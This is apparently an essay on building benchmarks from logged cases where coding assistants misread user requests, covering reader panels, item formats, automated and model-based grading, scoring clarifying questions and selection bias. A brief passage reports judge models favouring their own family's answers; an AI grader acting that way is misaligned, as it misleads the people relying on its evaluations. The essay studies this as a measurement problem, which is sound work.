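A lack of expertise can hide ambiguity as well as create it. The question of when the first Harry Potter film came out seems to have one answer until the reader learns that it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues found that over half of the Google questions they sampled had several answers, and that many of the ambiguities only became clear after research. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) likewise separates ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice from ambiguity visible on the surface. Readers who don't know that programmers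 use "paginate" for loading data in batches might all take it to mean adding page controls, while developers would be divided between the two meanings.

Readers can also disagree about a request that has only one correct reading. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), usually only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because some had difficulty imagining a different scenario. The panel should therefore consist of people who could do the assistant's job, which for a coding item means developers.

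If careful, competent readers disagree about a request, it may allow several readings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected up to 50 ratings for each of almost 500 sentence pairs and tested whether one cluster or several better predicted held-out ratings. For 20% of the pairs, they found a substantial second cluster, which random noise would not reproduce so consistently in new ratings.

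Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, showed that ambiguous wording can cause readers to disagree. Nine people read "John and Anna are married" and judged the claim that the two are not a couple. Four said the sentence contradicted the claim, and five said it left the matter open. When the sentence included "married to each other", all nine called it a contradiction. Across the ambiguous examples, agreement (kappa) was 0.12 for the original sentences and 0.67 for the clarified ones.

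When Liu, Wu and colleagues showed readers in that experiment the possible interpretations, an average of 93.7% accepted all the true ones, so the readers were not split into groups that each accepted only one. Step 3 therefore includes a question about other reasonable readings as well as the most likely one. A tick is only weak evidence, though, because readers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were close paraphrases of the original sentences.

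A builder can try the same experiment on the pagination request by giving some readers "could we add page links?" and others "could we load more memes as people scroll?" instead. If readers within each group agree, the word "paginate" caused the split, but if they still disagree, the problem is elsewhere in the item.

Readers can disagree more when they see more context. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, then sentences, then whole paragraphs, the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They suspect that people with little context rely on conventional meanings, but call the study exploratory because longer texts also take more effort to read. Readers might agree by convention that "could we paginate?" is a request for page controls if they see only that question, but disagree if they see all 77 turns. Agreement on a heavily trimmed item is therefore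 poor evidence that the original request was clear.

### Language models as readers

Using fifty developers per item is expensive. Language models would cost less, but the available evidence suggests they are a poor substitute, though little of it concerns requests from assistant logs.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models predict the split in people's labels. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. On the examples that divided people most, models trained to reason by solving problems with checkable answers beat comparable conventional models in only 18% of comparisons. The method of asking mattered more. On those same examples, a model that estimated the share of people who would choose a label did better than ten runs of the same model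 in 98% of comparisons. Running a model ten times therefore does not replace asking ten readers. Newer models have since superseded the ones tested and may do better. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied a different task, interpreting indirect prompts that the researchers had written themselves, and found that larger models came closer to people's interpretations.

Using several different models also has problems. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models gave conflicting but confident interpretations of ambiguous social situations and rarely left the uncertainty unresolved. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites Kulmizev and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement and varied between models.

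Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous may help. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognised ambiguity when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered the same kind of question directly when not asked about ambiguity. However, *Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that most models struggled to identify ambiguity and that some were biased towards saying yes. A builder who asks this question should therefore include plenty of clear requests, to see how often the model calls them ambiguous.

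A more basic reason not to let models vote on which requests are clear is that a benchmark's most valuable items are those that people understand but models misread. If models decided, these items would be removed first.

Models are more useful for suggesting readings that the writers missed. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that a model give several answers to an ambiguous request, each stating the interpretation it assumes. The builder could add these interpretations to the list in step 2 and leave the choice to people.

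### Sorting the items

The results lead to four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the readers and the log show |
|---|---|
| One reading | The lower end of the interval for the leading reading is at least two thirds, and the user's correction agrees with it |
| Several acceptable readings | At least two readings each attract a fifth or more of the readers, the user's is among them, and a wrong guess is easy to undo |
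| Ask first | Readers split or can't tell, a wrong guess would be costly, and one answer from the user would settle the matter |
| Discard | Anything else, including items where readers agree on a reading that the user rejected |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the builder should publish them before recruiting readers. The middle two outcomes differ in how much harm a wrong guess would do. If readers can't tell whether "delete the duplicates" means records with the same name or the same email address, an assistant that guesses could destroy data, whereas one that picks the wrong kind of chart wastes a minute. The scoring rule sets how much credit a clarifying question earns.

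With only ten readers, the invented pagination item would stay unclassified because the interval starts at 0.49. Suppose the builder adds forty more readers, and 40 of the 50 choose page controls. The item then has one reading, as long as the messages after turn 80 confirm that the developer wanted page controls. In that case, a model that builds infinite scroll has misread the request.

If instead 27 choose page controls and 20 choose infinite scroll, both readings are acceptable, since the developer can have the page changed again. The original agent's response then no longer counts as a mistake. The item could still catch a model that splits the data into batches without changing what the visitor sees, but it would test much less than the builder had hoped.

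### When readers agree and the user meant something else

High agreement doesn't guarantee that readers have found the user's meaning. When the reading they agree on conflicts with the user's later "correction", the builder should first look for a fault in the procedure. The item may omit context from the full log that readers would have used, or the user may have changed their mind.

The readers may also all understand a phrase differently from the user. If a British user asks an assistant to "table the budget for Thursday", they probably want it on Thursday's agenda, but a panel of Americans could agree unanimously that the user wants to postpone it, and no agreement measure would reveal the problem. A builder who knows where the user comes from should recruit some readers with the same background.

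If none of these explanations applies, the context did not show what the user meant, so the user's meaning can't be the reference reading. The readers' choice can't be either, because it would reward models for doing what the user rejected. The builder should discard the item but count such cases. If readers choose the original assistant's interpretation in 30 of 100 incidents, competent people would have made about 30% of the logged misreadings too, and better reading alone could not have prevented those.

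### Whether sorting throws away the hard cases

One objection to this filtering is that vague requests were the reason for building the benchmark. Tang and colleagues traced many misreadings to underspecified requests, and keeping only requests that readers interpret the same way could remove many of these cases. Liu, Wu and colleagues argue that models' handling of ambiguity had gone unstudied partly because benchmark builders systematically excluded ambiguous examples. Plank argues that filtering out low-agreement examples also wastes data and can make a trained model worse.

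The loss could be large. When Pan and colleagues asked people to predict the next action in a clip, participants saw several reasonable answers in 32.8% of cases and no reliable answer in another 29.1%, so keeping only the rest would leave 38%.

But the four-way rule keeps many contested items and changes what counts as a good response to them. It discards those for which the builder can't defend any standard. Keeping these with a single "correct" answer would make good and weak models harder to tell apart. Suppose a good model interprets 90% of sound items correctly and a weak one 60%. If half the benchmark's items have two equally well-supported readings and the builder picked one, both models will score about 50% on that half. Their overall scores become 70% and 55%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15.

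Items that readers agree on can still be hard for models. In Pan and colleagues' study, people agreed most about the immediate goal and averaged 78.3 out of 100 on it, while the better of the two models compared scored 59.7. This evidence comes from video, but a request can also be clear to a developer who has followed a long session and hard for a model that loses track of it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose another way to keep contested items, by testing whether a model can predict the full spread of human judgements. Predicting that spread could help an assistant decide when to ask. Acting on a request is a different task, because the assistant has to build one version of the page or ask which one the developer wants. If a tenth of readers would expect infinite scroll, building it one time in ten doesn't help the developer.

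The objection is strongest when the builder deletes contested items without keeping a record of them. Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels instead of only the majority label. A benchmark builder can likewise publish the discarded items with their individual labels, if the users' consent allows it, so that others can apply a different rule for which items to keep.

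## What the item asks of the model and how the answer is scored

After readers agree on what a request meant, the builder must decide what the tested model should do with it. The model can answer the original request, state what the request means, judge the answer the user received, or respond to the user's complaint. These tasks measure different things, so each needs its own scoring rule.

### Four items from one incident

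The pagination incident can take all four forms, as long as the messages after turn 80 confirm that the developer wanted separate pages.

| Form | Where the input ends | What the model has to do | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | The request at turn 77 | Carry on as the coding agent | Visitors can move between separate pages of memes |
| State the reading | The request at turn 77 | Say what the developer is asking for | "Separate pages", in any wording |
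| Judge | The agent's infinite scroll at turn 78 | Predict whether the developer will be satisfied | "No" |
| Recover | The developer's question at turn 79 | Carry on as the coding agent | The model recognises that the developer expected pages, and builds or offers them |

The first form is the closest to what users experience, because the model has to detect the ambiguity in the request without a hint. It is also the most expensive to run, and a model can fail it by writing faulty code even if it read the request correctly.

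An item can ask directly what the request means, so the model doesn't have to write code. The builder might offer five options: page controls, infinite scroll, loading memes in batches with no visible change, an explanation of whether pagination is possible, and "can't tell". But the question reveals the ambiguity, which made a difference in Su and Cardie's tests, so this form will probably overstate how well a model interprets requests in ordinary use. It is more useful for diagnosis. If a model answers that the developer wants separate pages and then builds infinite scroll, it could work out the meaning but didn't apply it.

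In the judging form, every logged misreading has the same correct answer, so a model that always predicts dissatisfaction would get full marks. The builder therefore has to mix in responses that users liked. A model can also be right for the wrong reason, for example by predicting that the developer would be dissatisfied with the length of the agent's reply. Asking for the reason and scoring it too would catch this.

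In the recovery form, the input includes the complaint, which changes what a reader can infer about the request. The slide incident makes a poor item at turn 7 because nothing in the question shows which layout the developer wants. At turn 9, the developer asks for 16:9 landscape throughout, so the incident makes a fair recovery item.

Recovery can be scored without a judge. In *Repairs in a Block World*, a person tells a robot to pick up one of ten blocks, the robot points to the wrong one, and the person corrects it. The model passes if the position it then gives overlaps the right block. People who took the robot's place chose the right block 68% of the time from the first instruction and 75% after a correction. GPT-4o scored 30% and 41%. A smaller model that the team trained only on corrections reached 58% after a correction but 21% on first instructions. These are 2024 models, but the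 last result is a good reason not to average the recovery form with the others, since a model can learn to use corrections and still be bad at first readings.

### Three of the forms at scale

*UXBench*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, uses every form except asking the model to state its reading of the request. The team first removed unsafe content from the logs. One model then proposed failures, and a second graded each proposal from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including credibility and severity. The team kept cases with an average grade of at least 4 and no grade below 3, and people checked the result.

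In 2,000 of the 7,400 items, the model predicts the user's reaction to a reply, and the user was satisfied in half of these. In another 4,900, it writes a new reply to replace one that drew negative feedback. The last 500 end with a complaint that the model has to answer. The team trained a judge on some 17,000 user reactions to mark the written replies as good or bad.

Here are seven of the 26 models. All figures are percentages.

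| Model | Reactions predicted correctly | Bad replies recognised | Good new replies | Good recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3 | 61.5 | 44.5 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 65.1 | 30.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2 | 55.7 | 41.2 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 51.5 | 44.3 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.5 | 40.9 | 56.6 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6 | 11.6 | 35.9 | 3.6 |

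Newer models have replaced several of these, but the differences between the columns are still informative. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted reactions best, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best new replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered best. GPT-5.2 recognised more bad replies than any other untrained model, but only GPT-5 mini scored lower on writing new replies. Either recognising a bad reply and writing a good one are separate skills, or the trained judge gives lower scores to the way GPT models write.

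An overall score can hide a model's tendency to approve of everything. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the good replies and almost none of the bad ones, so its overall score was slightly better than chance. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised 50.3% of the bad replies at low reasoning effort and 61.5% at high effort.

Three people with call-centre experience also tried the prediction task, on 50 cases each. They were right 66%, 68% and 74% of the time, and recognised 72% to 76% of the bad replies. With so few cases, it is unclear whether people do better or worse than the best models overall, but they seem to lean less towards approval.

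*UXBench* measures dissatisfaction, so none of these scores specifically measures how well a model reads requests. Misunderstood intent accounts for only 11.5% of the bad replies in the prediction task, compared with 34.3% for verbosity and 24.8% for unfinished work. A model that recognised none of the misreadings could still recognise the other 88.5% of the bad replies.

The recovery results show more about how models respond to complaints than about whether they understand the request. Of the replies to complaints, 46% relied mainly on an apology, 3.6% went straight to fixing the problem, and 1.6% asked what was wrong. To find out whether a model has now understood the request, a builder would have to ignore the apology and check what the model does next.

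### Checks that a program can run

Running a response is the most reliable way to score it, provided the check separates the two readings. A program could open the memes page in a browser, record which memes are showing, and try the page's links and buttons until one brings up a different set. A response that added infinite scroll would fail, because new memes would appear below the old ones. A response that only made the server send memes in batches would also fail, because nothing would change on screen.

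Even this check can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. A "sort by newest" button also replaces one set of memes with another, so the program should confirm that it can get back to the first set. The check will reject correct answers if it requires details the developer didn't ask for, such as a button labelled "Next" when the site uses numbered links, or a web address ending in "page=2" when the site changes pages without changing the address.

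The builder can find faults in the check by writing several solutions before testing any model. Numbered links, a "next" button and a drop-down list of pages should pass, while infinite scroll, a "load more" button and batching alone should fail. If any of the six gets the wrong verdict, the check needs work.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that was for a time the standard comparison for coding models, had faults of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

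The 59.4% applies to a sample chosen because models did badly on it, so the rate across all 500 problems is probably lower. But it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, which is far more than the gap between most leading models' scores. The problems that no model could solve were the most likely to have broken tests. Items made from misreadings have the same weakness, because an item that every model fails may look like a valuable hard case when the scoring rule is wrong.

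To distinguish bugs from misreadings, the builder should read the model's plan as well as run its code, and record one of three outcomes: the model understood the request and its code works, it understood the request but its code is faulty, or it misread the request. Only the third lowers the model's score for interpreting requests.

### Written conditions

Many requests have no result that a program can test, so builders write down what a good answer must achieve and have a person or model check it. In *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) automated this for 3,286 programming questions from GitHub. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read each discussion and extracted "satisfaction conditions", which describe what the user needs without prescribing how to provide it. Its instructions included examples of conditions that were too specific ("Use numpy.where(...)"), too generic ("A working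 solution") and about right ("Vectorized conditional selection").

For the pagination request, "visitors can move between separate pages" rules out the wrong reading and still allows different designs. "Add numbered links" would be too specific, and "make the memes easier to browse" would be too generic because infinite scroll satisfies it.

When programmers reviewed the extracted conditions, they judged 86.3% of them accurate but considered the list complete in only 65.7% of reviews. For C++ questions, almost every condition was accurate, yet 73.3% of reviews found something missing. Kim, Garg and colleagues worry that these gaps could penalise models unfairly. Passing wrong answers seems a more likely concern, because a judge that relies on the list won't check a condition that isn't there. If the missing condition is the one that separates two readings, an answer based on the wrong reading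 will pass.

The conditions also come from the whole discussion, including requests the user made after seeing an answer. A builder working with misreadings should take them from the reference reading instead, so that the user's later changes of mind don't become requirements.

CodeAssistBench also has a simulated user who knows the conditions and replies to the tested model for up to ten turns, so a model that starts with the wrong reading can learn the right one from the user's objections. This suits the benchmark's own purpose but not an item about misreading, because the final verdict shows only whether the model eventually reached the right reading. To find out how the model first read the request, the builder has to score its first response, before the simulated user replies.

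A checklist can also score understanding a request separately from fulfilling it. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) simulated 1,200 everyday scenarios and gave assistants one score for recognising what the user wanted and another for providing it. It also scored explicit and implicit intentions separately.

| Model | Explicit: recognised / completed | Implicit: recognised / completed |
|---|---|---|
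| GPT-5 | 79.5 / 76.9 | 52.2 / 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 80.6 / 75.8 | 59.3 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 / 58.4 | 40.3 / 33.8 |

On explicit intentions, the small Llama model scored about 12 points lower for completing than for recognising them, while GPT-5's gap was under 3 points. A single score would have made Llama look much worse at recognising intentions than it was. The low implicit scores are harder to interpret because the simulated users' unstated wishes came from generated profiles and circumstances, and some may have been impossible to infer from the conversation. The scores are also averages from three judge models, GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which were among the models tested.

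### What the grader sees

A model that grades answers can also misread the request, and Liu and colleagues showed how much its choice depends on the information it is given. They took conversations in which a user had complained about the assistant's first answer, and had a reward model choose between that answer and the one the assistant wrote after the complaint. The reward model made this choice twice, once with only the original request and once with the user's complaint added.

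| Source of the conversations | Second answer wins, grader sees the complaint | Second answer wins, grader sees only the request |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS (people comparing chatbots) | 58% | 25% |
| WildChat (everyday use) | 74% | 29% |

The same two answers changed places. Without the complaint, the grader usually preferred the answer that the user had rejected.

Part of the swing may arise because an assistant that has just received a complaint may open with an apology or refer to its earlier attempt, which looks odd as a reply to the original request. But the verdict also swung when Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the replies. On WildChat, the rewritten replies beat the rejected ones 84% of the time when the grader saw the complaint and 46% when it didn't.

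For an item with one agreed reading, the grader should receive that reading as a plain statement, such as "the developer wants visitors to be able to move between separate pages", rather than the developer's raw complaint. A grader given the complaint "how do i navigate to the next page!?" might reward a response for including navigation instructions, which the developer needed only because the agent had built the wrong thing.

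### What the grader prefers

Judge models also differ in which answers they prefer. *UXBench* reports that GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 80.6% of 500 cases. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same two models, it preferred its own answers in 83.8% of cases. A benchmark that used either judge would report a clear winner, but which model won would depend on the judge.

The evidence for what the team calls strong self-preference is stronger for GPT-5.2 than for Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers may have been better, since Claude Opus 4.7 also preferred them to its own in 74.2% of cases, and the judge trained on user reactions ranked Gemini first. Claude Opus 4.7 consistently rated its own family below its rivals, so a builder can't correct for bias by assuming that every judge errs in its own favour.

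Some judges barely distinguish between the models they grade. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked more than 91% of every model's answers as good, which leaves almost no room to rank the models.

The team trained a judge on real reactions. It recognised 82.1% of good replies and 72.4% of bad ones, a better balance than any untrained model achieved. Human experts also preferred the reply it had marked as good in 83.3% of comparisons, but there were only 30 pairs, and the team had chosen pairs that the judge clearly distinguished. The judge may not be neutral, since it is built on Tencent's Hunyuan model and one of the tested models was Hunyuan.

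If a judge's error rates are known, a builder can correct a score for them. Suppose the judge passes a share t of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones. When the true share of good answers is g, the judge will report

m = tg + f(1 − g)

and so

g = (m − f) / (t − f)

For the *UXBench* judge, t is 0.821 and f is 1 − 0.724, or 0.276. The correction lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for new replies only slightly, from 57.1% to about 54%, but it makes the best recovery score, 12.8%, negative. A judge that passes 27.6% of bad answers should give a model at least about 28%, even if all its recoveries are bad, yet every model scored less than half of that.

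The judge must therefore be much harsher on recoveries than on the replies that the team used to measure its accuracy. Perhaps it has learned to give low scores after a complaint, when users may well be hard to please. If so, a low score reflects the user's mood as much as the model's reply, and the 12.8% can't be read as the share of recoveries that a neutral person would call good. A builder has to measure a judge's errors separately for each form of item.

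It also helps to ask the judge a narrow question. "Can visitors move between separate pages?" leaves much less room for preferences about length and tone than "Is this a good response?" The question has to come from the item's own reference reading, not from a ready-made rubric. In *UXBench*, three leading models scored replies against general quality rubrics and recognised only 20.0% to 42.4% of the bad ones.

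### What a clarifying question should earn

A model that asks "Do you want page links, or should more memes load as people scroll?" has avoided misreading the request without doing the task. How much credit it gets should depend on how much the question inconveniences the user, how much trouble a wrong guess would cause, and how likely a guess is to be right.

The following costs are invented, in minutes of the user's time.

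| What the assistant does | "Could we paginate?" | "Delete the duplicates" |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the right reading | 0 | 0 |
| Acts on the wrong reading | 5 | 120 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, W the cost of acting wrongly and A the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − p)W on average, so asking is better when

A < (1 − p)W

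which is the same as

p < 1 − A/W

For the pagination request, the threshold is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. If 40 of 50 readers choose page controls and the builder takes p as 0.8, acting costs one minute on average and asking costs two, so the assistant should go ahead. If only 27 of 50 choose page controls, acting costs 2.3 minutes and a question is slightly better. For the duplicates, the threshold is above 0.98, so the assistant should ask even when it is 95% sure. (The share of readers is only an estimate of p.)

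A useless question changes the sum. If the user's answer settles the matter only with probability r, and the assistant otherwise has to guess as before, asking is better when

p < 1 − A/(rW)

A general question such as "Could you tell me more about what you want?" might resolve the pagination request half the time. The threshold then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the assistant would do better to guess in almost every case. A scoring rule should therefore give credit only for a question whose answer would distinguish between the readings and wasn't already given earlier in the conversation.

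To turn these times into points, the builder can give 1 for the right action, 0 for the wrong one and 1 − A/W for a good question. A question about pagination would earn 0.6 points and one about the duplicates 0.98. The expected score for acting is then p, so a model that maximises its score will ask exactly when asking saves the user time.

Simpler scoring rules soon run into problems. A benchmark might have 80 requests like the pagination one, which a model reads correctly 90% of the time, and 20 like the duplicates one, where it can only guess between two readings. The table compares three ways the model could behave.

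| The assistant | Score if any question earns 1 | Score if no question earns anything | Minutes the users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 82 | 82 | 1,240 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Asks only about duplicates | 92 | 72 | 80 |

The third assistant is by far the best for users, but neither scoring rule ranks it first. Giving full credit for questions rewards asking every time, and giving them no credit rewards guessing, even when a wrong guess deletes someone's data.

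Assistants can also act and state the assumption: "I've added page links. Tell me if you wanted scrolling instead." The guess can still be wrong, but it does less harm because the user finds out at once. The builder can therefore score this option as an action with a lower W. In the duplicates case, W should not be lowered unless the deletion can be undone.

### A benchmark where asking every time wins

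RIFTS, the benchmark that Shaikh and colleagues built from WildChat, is the clearest real example of these problems. It uses only the first message of each conversation to test whether a model asks a question when, and only when, it should.

To find suitable messages, Shaikh and colleagues trained a forecaster, a small language model that reads a user's message and predicts what the user will do next without seeing the assistant's reply. The user might correct a misunderstanding, seek clarification, build on the answer, or do none of these. This is hard to predict from one message, and the forecaster scored 0.61 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept only messages for which the forecast matched what the user did next in the log. They then took roughly the 150 most confident cases of each type from each of three data splits, for 1,740 in all.

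The scoring rule gives one point for the expected kind of response and nothing otherwise.

| What the user went on to do | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Correct or rephrase | A clarifying question |
| Seek clarification | A clarifying question |
| Build on the answer | A follow-up question |
| None of these | Neither kind of question |

The seven models tested scored 23.23% on average. They were right 96.09% of the time when no question was needed and 2.22% of the time when one was, which means they hardly ever asked. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3.1. All are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

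The test set has 578 messages, and a clarifying question earns the point on 291 of them. A program that replied "Could you clarify?" to everything would score 50.3%, nearly twice the best score among the seven models, while one that never asked anything would score 24.0%, about the same as the models.

This also affects the remedy Shaikh and colleagues propose. Using a forecaster to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question raised the model's score from 23% to 54.5%, but that is only about 4 points better than asking every time.

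The proportions are the main cause. Half of the RIFTS messages call for a clarifying question because the builders sampled each type equally, whereas in WildChat about one first message in eight led to a correction or a rephrasing. Equal groups make it easier to measure each type separately, but they become a problem when someone combines the results into one score.

Some of the expected questions are also doubtful. A direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" earns nothing, though most people would be content with a list of common causes. A direct answer also earns nothing when the user asks for a prediction of a football result, but there the assistant lacked current information, which asking the user would not supply. These users had trouble afterwards, according to the log, but there is no evidence in it that a question would have prevented the trouble, and readers never checked whether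 the messages were unclear.

Before publishing a benchmark that gives credit for clarifying questions, a builder should score two dummy programs on it, one that always asks and one that never does. If either scores close to the best real model, the builder needs to change the points or the proportion of items that call for a question.

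## What a score on items made from past failures shows

Each item is in the set because an assistant once misread the request. The set is therefore a poor sample of what users ask, and it lowers scores most for the model whose failures the builder collected. For this reason alone, two equally good models can score 30 points apart.

### Why the original model does worst

Suppose 90% of requests are easy for a model, A, and it misreads each of them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, and it misreads each of those with probability 0.5. Overall, it misreads 6.8% of requests (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5).

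A builder now collects A's misreadings from the logs. Hard requests are only a tenth of the traffic but account for about 74% of the misreadings, and the rest are accidents on easy requests. When the builder replays the collection, A will misread about half of the hard requests again and almost none of the easy ones. Its expected failure rate on its own past failures is

E[p²] / E[p]

where p is A's probability of misreading a particular request and E is the average over all requests. For A this is 0.0254/0.068, or about 37%.

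Another model, B, also misreads 6.8% of requests, but its failures are unrelated to A's. For B, A's failures are an ordinary sample of requests, so it misreads 6.8% of them and scores 93%. A scores 63%, although users would find the two models equally good. Even a model that misreads 20% of all requests, nearly three times as many as A, would score 80% if its failures were also unrelated to A's.

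The builder must also score A on new responses, because the logged ones are all failures by definition. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, excluded questions that leading models could already answer. The models still got a few right on the finished test, because their answers vary from run to run.

### How far models share weaknesses

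B's 6.8% depends on the assumption that the two models' weaknesses are unrelated. If q is B's probability of misreading a request, B's expected failure rate on A's past failures is

E[q] + Cov(p, q) / E[p]

The covariance is zero when the models' weaknesses are unrelated and positive when the same requests are hard for both models. If half of A's hard requests are also hard for B, B misreads about 20% of the set. If all of them are, B misreads 37%, the same as A. In that case the comparison is fair, but both scores still greatly overstate how often the models misread ordinary requests.

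Models do share weaknesses to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are correlated, more so among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten families of benchmarks and measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, after correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. (They judged likeness by how much a compression program could save by compressing two models' answers together.)

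The overlap can be much larger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting may exaggerate the overlap, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies measured misread requests, so the right figure for B could be anywhere between 7% and 37%. A builder with logs from two assistants can narrow that range by replaying each assistant's logged failures on the other.

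### What happened to test sets selected this way

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough experiment on this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four sets of language-understanding questions and filtered them separately with each of 18 models. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the text and removed the questions that the classifiers could usually answer. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

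On MNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. These scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank, and the ranking varied with the choice of filter. When a model was tested on questions it had filtered itself, its rank nearly always fell several places and never rose.

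Phang and colleagues also examined questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, which is closer to collecting failures. Two rounds of one such set targeted RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. These models are long out of date, though the statistical effect doesn't depend on their age.

Filtering with stronger models also left more questions that human annotators had disagreed about. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Mislabelled questions will build up in a set of failures, because even a perfect model fails them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions are mislabelled, and a model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It fails 49 of those and all 20 mislabelled ones, so mislabelled questions are 2% of the candidates but 29% of the failures.

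Something like this may have happened in *Humanity's Last Exam*. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The equivalent fault in a benchmark of misreadings occurs when a user changed their mind and a correct reading went into the log as a failure. Blind readers are the main protection against this.

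The closest evidence for real assistant logs comes from *UXBench*. Its trained judge rated an average of 45.9% of the models' new replies as good, compared with 84.1% on Arena-Hard, 81.8% on WildBench and 69.1% on AlpacaEval, three public benchmarks not built from failures. *UXBench* attributes the gap to "failure-prone user queries".

Selection probably explains some of the gap, but the sets differ in other ways. The *UXBench* conversations are mostly in Chinese and average about five turns, while the other three benchmarks are in English and have at most two or three. The judge was trained on reactions to the same Chinese assistant that supplied the test items, so it may give higher scores to English answers of the same quality. *UXBench* also contains 1,000 conversations in which the user was satisfied. Having models write new replies to those requests too would have allowed a better comparison,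 because the language, assistant and judge would have been the same for both sets.

### Collecting failures from several models

One remedy is to take incidents from several assistants. *ProactiveBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, filtered its items with 22 models from 10 families to make the result less dependent on any one model. It argues that the filtering will not affect future models because they will all be tested on the same data, but A and B were also tested on the same data, and A scored 30 points lower than B.

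If half the items come from A and half from B, A and B each misread about 22% of the set, so the comparison between them is fair. But a third model, C, which is just as good and contributed no items, misreads 6.8% and appears to be the best. To avoid this, the builder can leave out a model's own incidents when scoring it, and preferably those of closely related models too. A, B and C then all misread 6.8%. But the models are no longer scored on the same items, so some may get an easier set.

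The public coding logs make this difficult because SpecStory exports don't include the model's name. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses that Tang and colleagues annotated in the Entire.io sessions, so a builder relying on those sessions would mostly collect failures by one company's models.

Repeated replay helps show which failures are habitual. If A replays each item ten times, about 82% of the accidental failures on easy requests will never recur, while A will fail nearly every hard request at least once. The replays are better used to describe the items than to choose them, because discarding the items that A now gets right makes the selection problem worse. A's failure rate on the remaining items would be about 47%, while B's would still be 6.8%.

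### Adding requests that the assistant understood

The builder can also include requests that the assistant read correctly, taken from the same logs. Matching these to the misread ones by project, length and position in the conversation makes it easier to see what was difficult about the misread ones. Without matching, length alone could explain a difference in scores. In *UXBench*'s judging task, for example, requests that got unsatisfactory replies averaged 26 characters, and those that got satisfactory replies averaged 39.

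These controls also show when a model has become too quick to treat requests as ambiguous. Such a model will score badly on them if it responds "Do you mean page links or scrolling?" when the developer has just said which one they want.

For estimating how often a model misreads ordinary requests, a random sample of understood requests is better than a matched one. A misreads 37% of its past failures and 4.6% of its past successes. Failures are 6.8% of its traffic and successes are 93.2%, so the weighted average is

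0.068 × 37.3% + 0.932 × 4.6% = 6.8%

which is A's true rate. The same calculation gives 6.8% for B, so the bias has gone.

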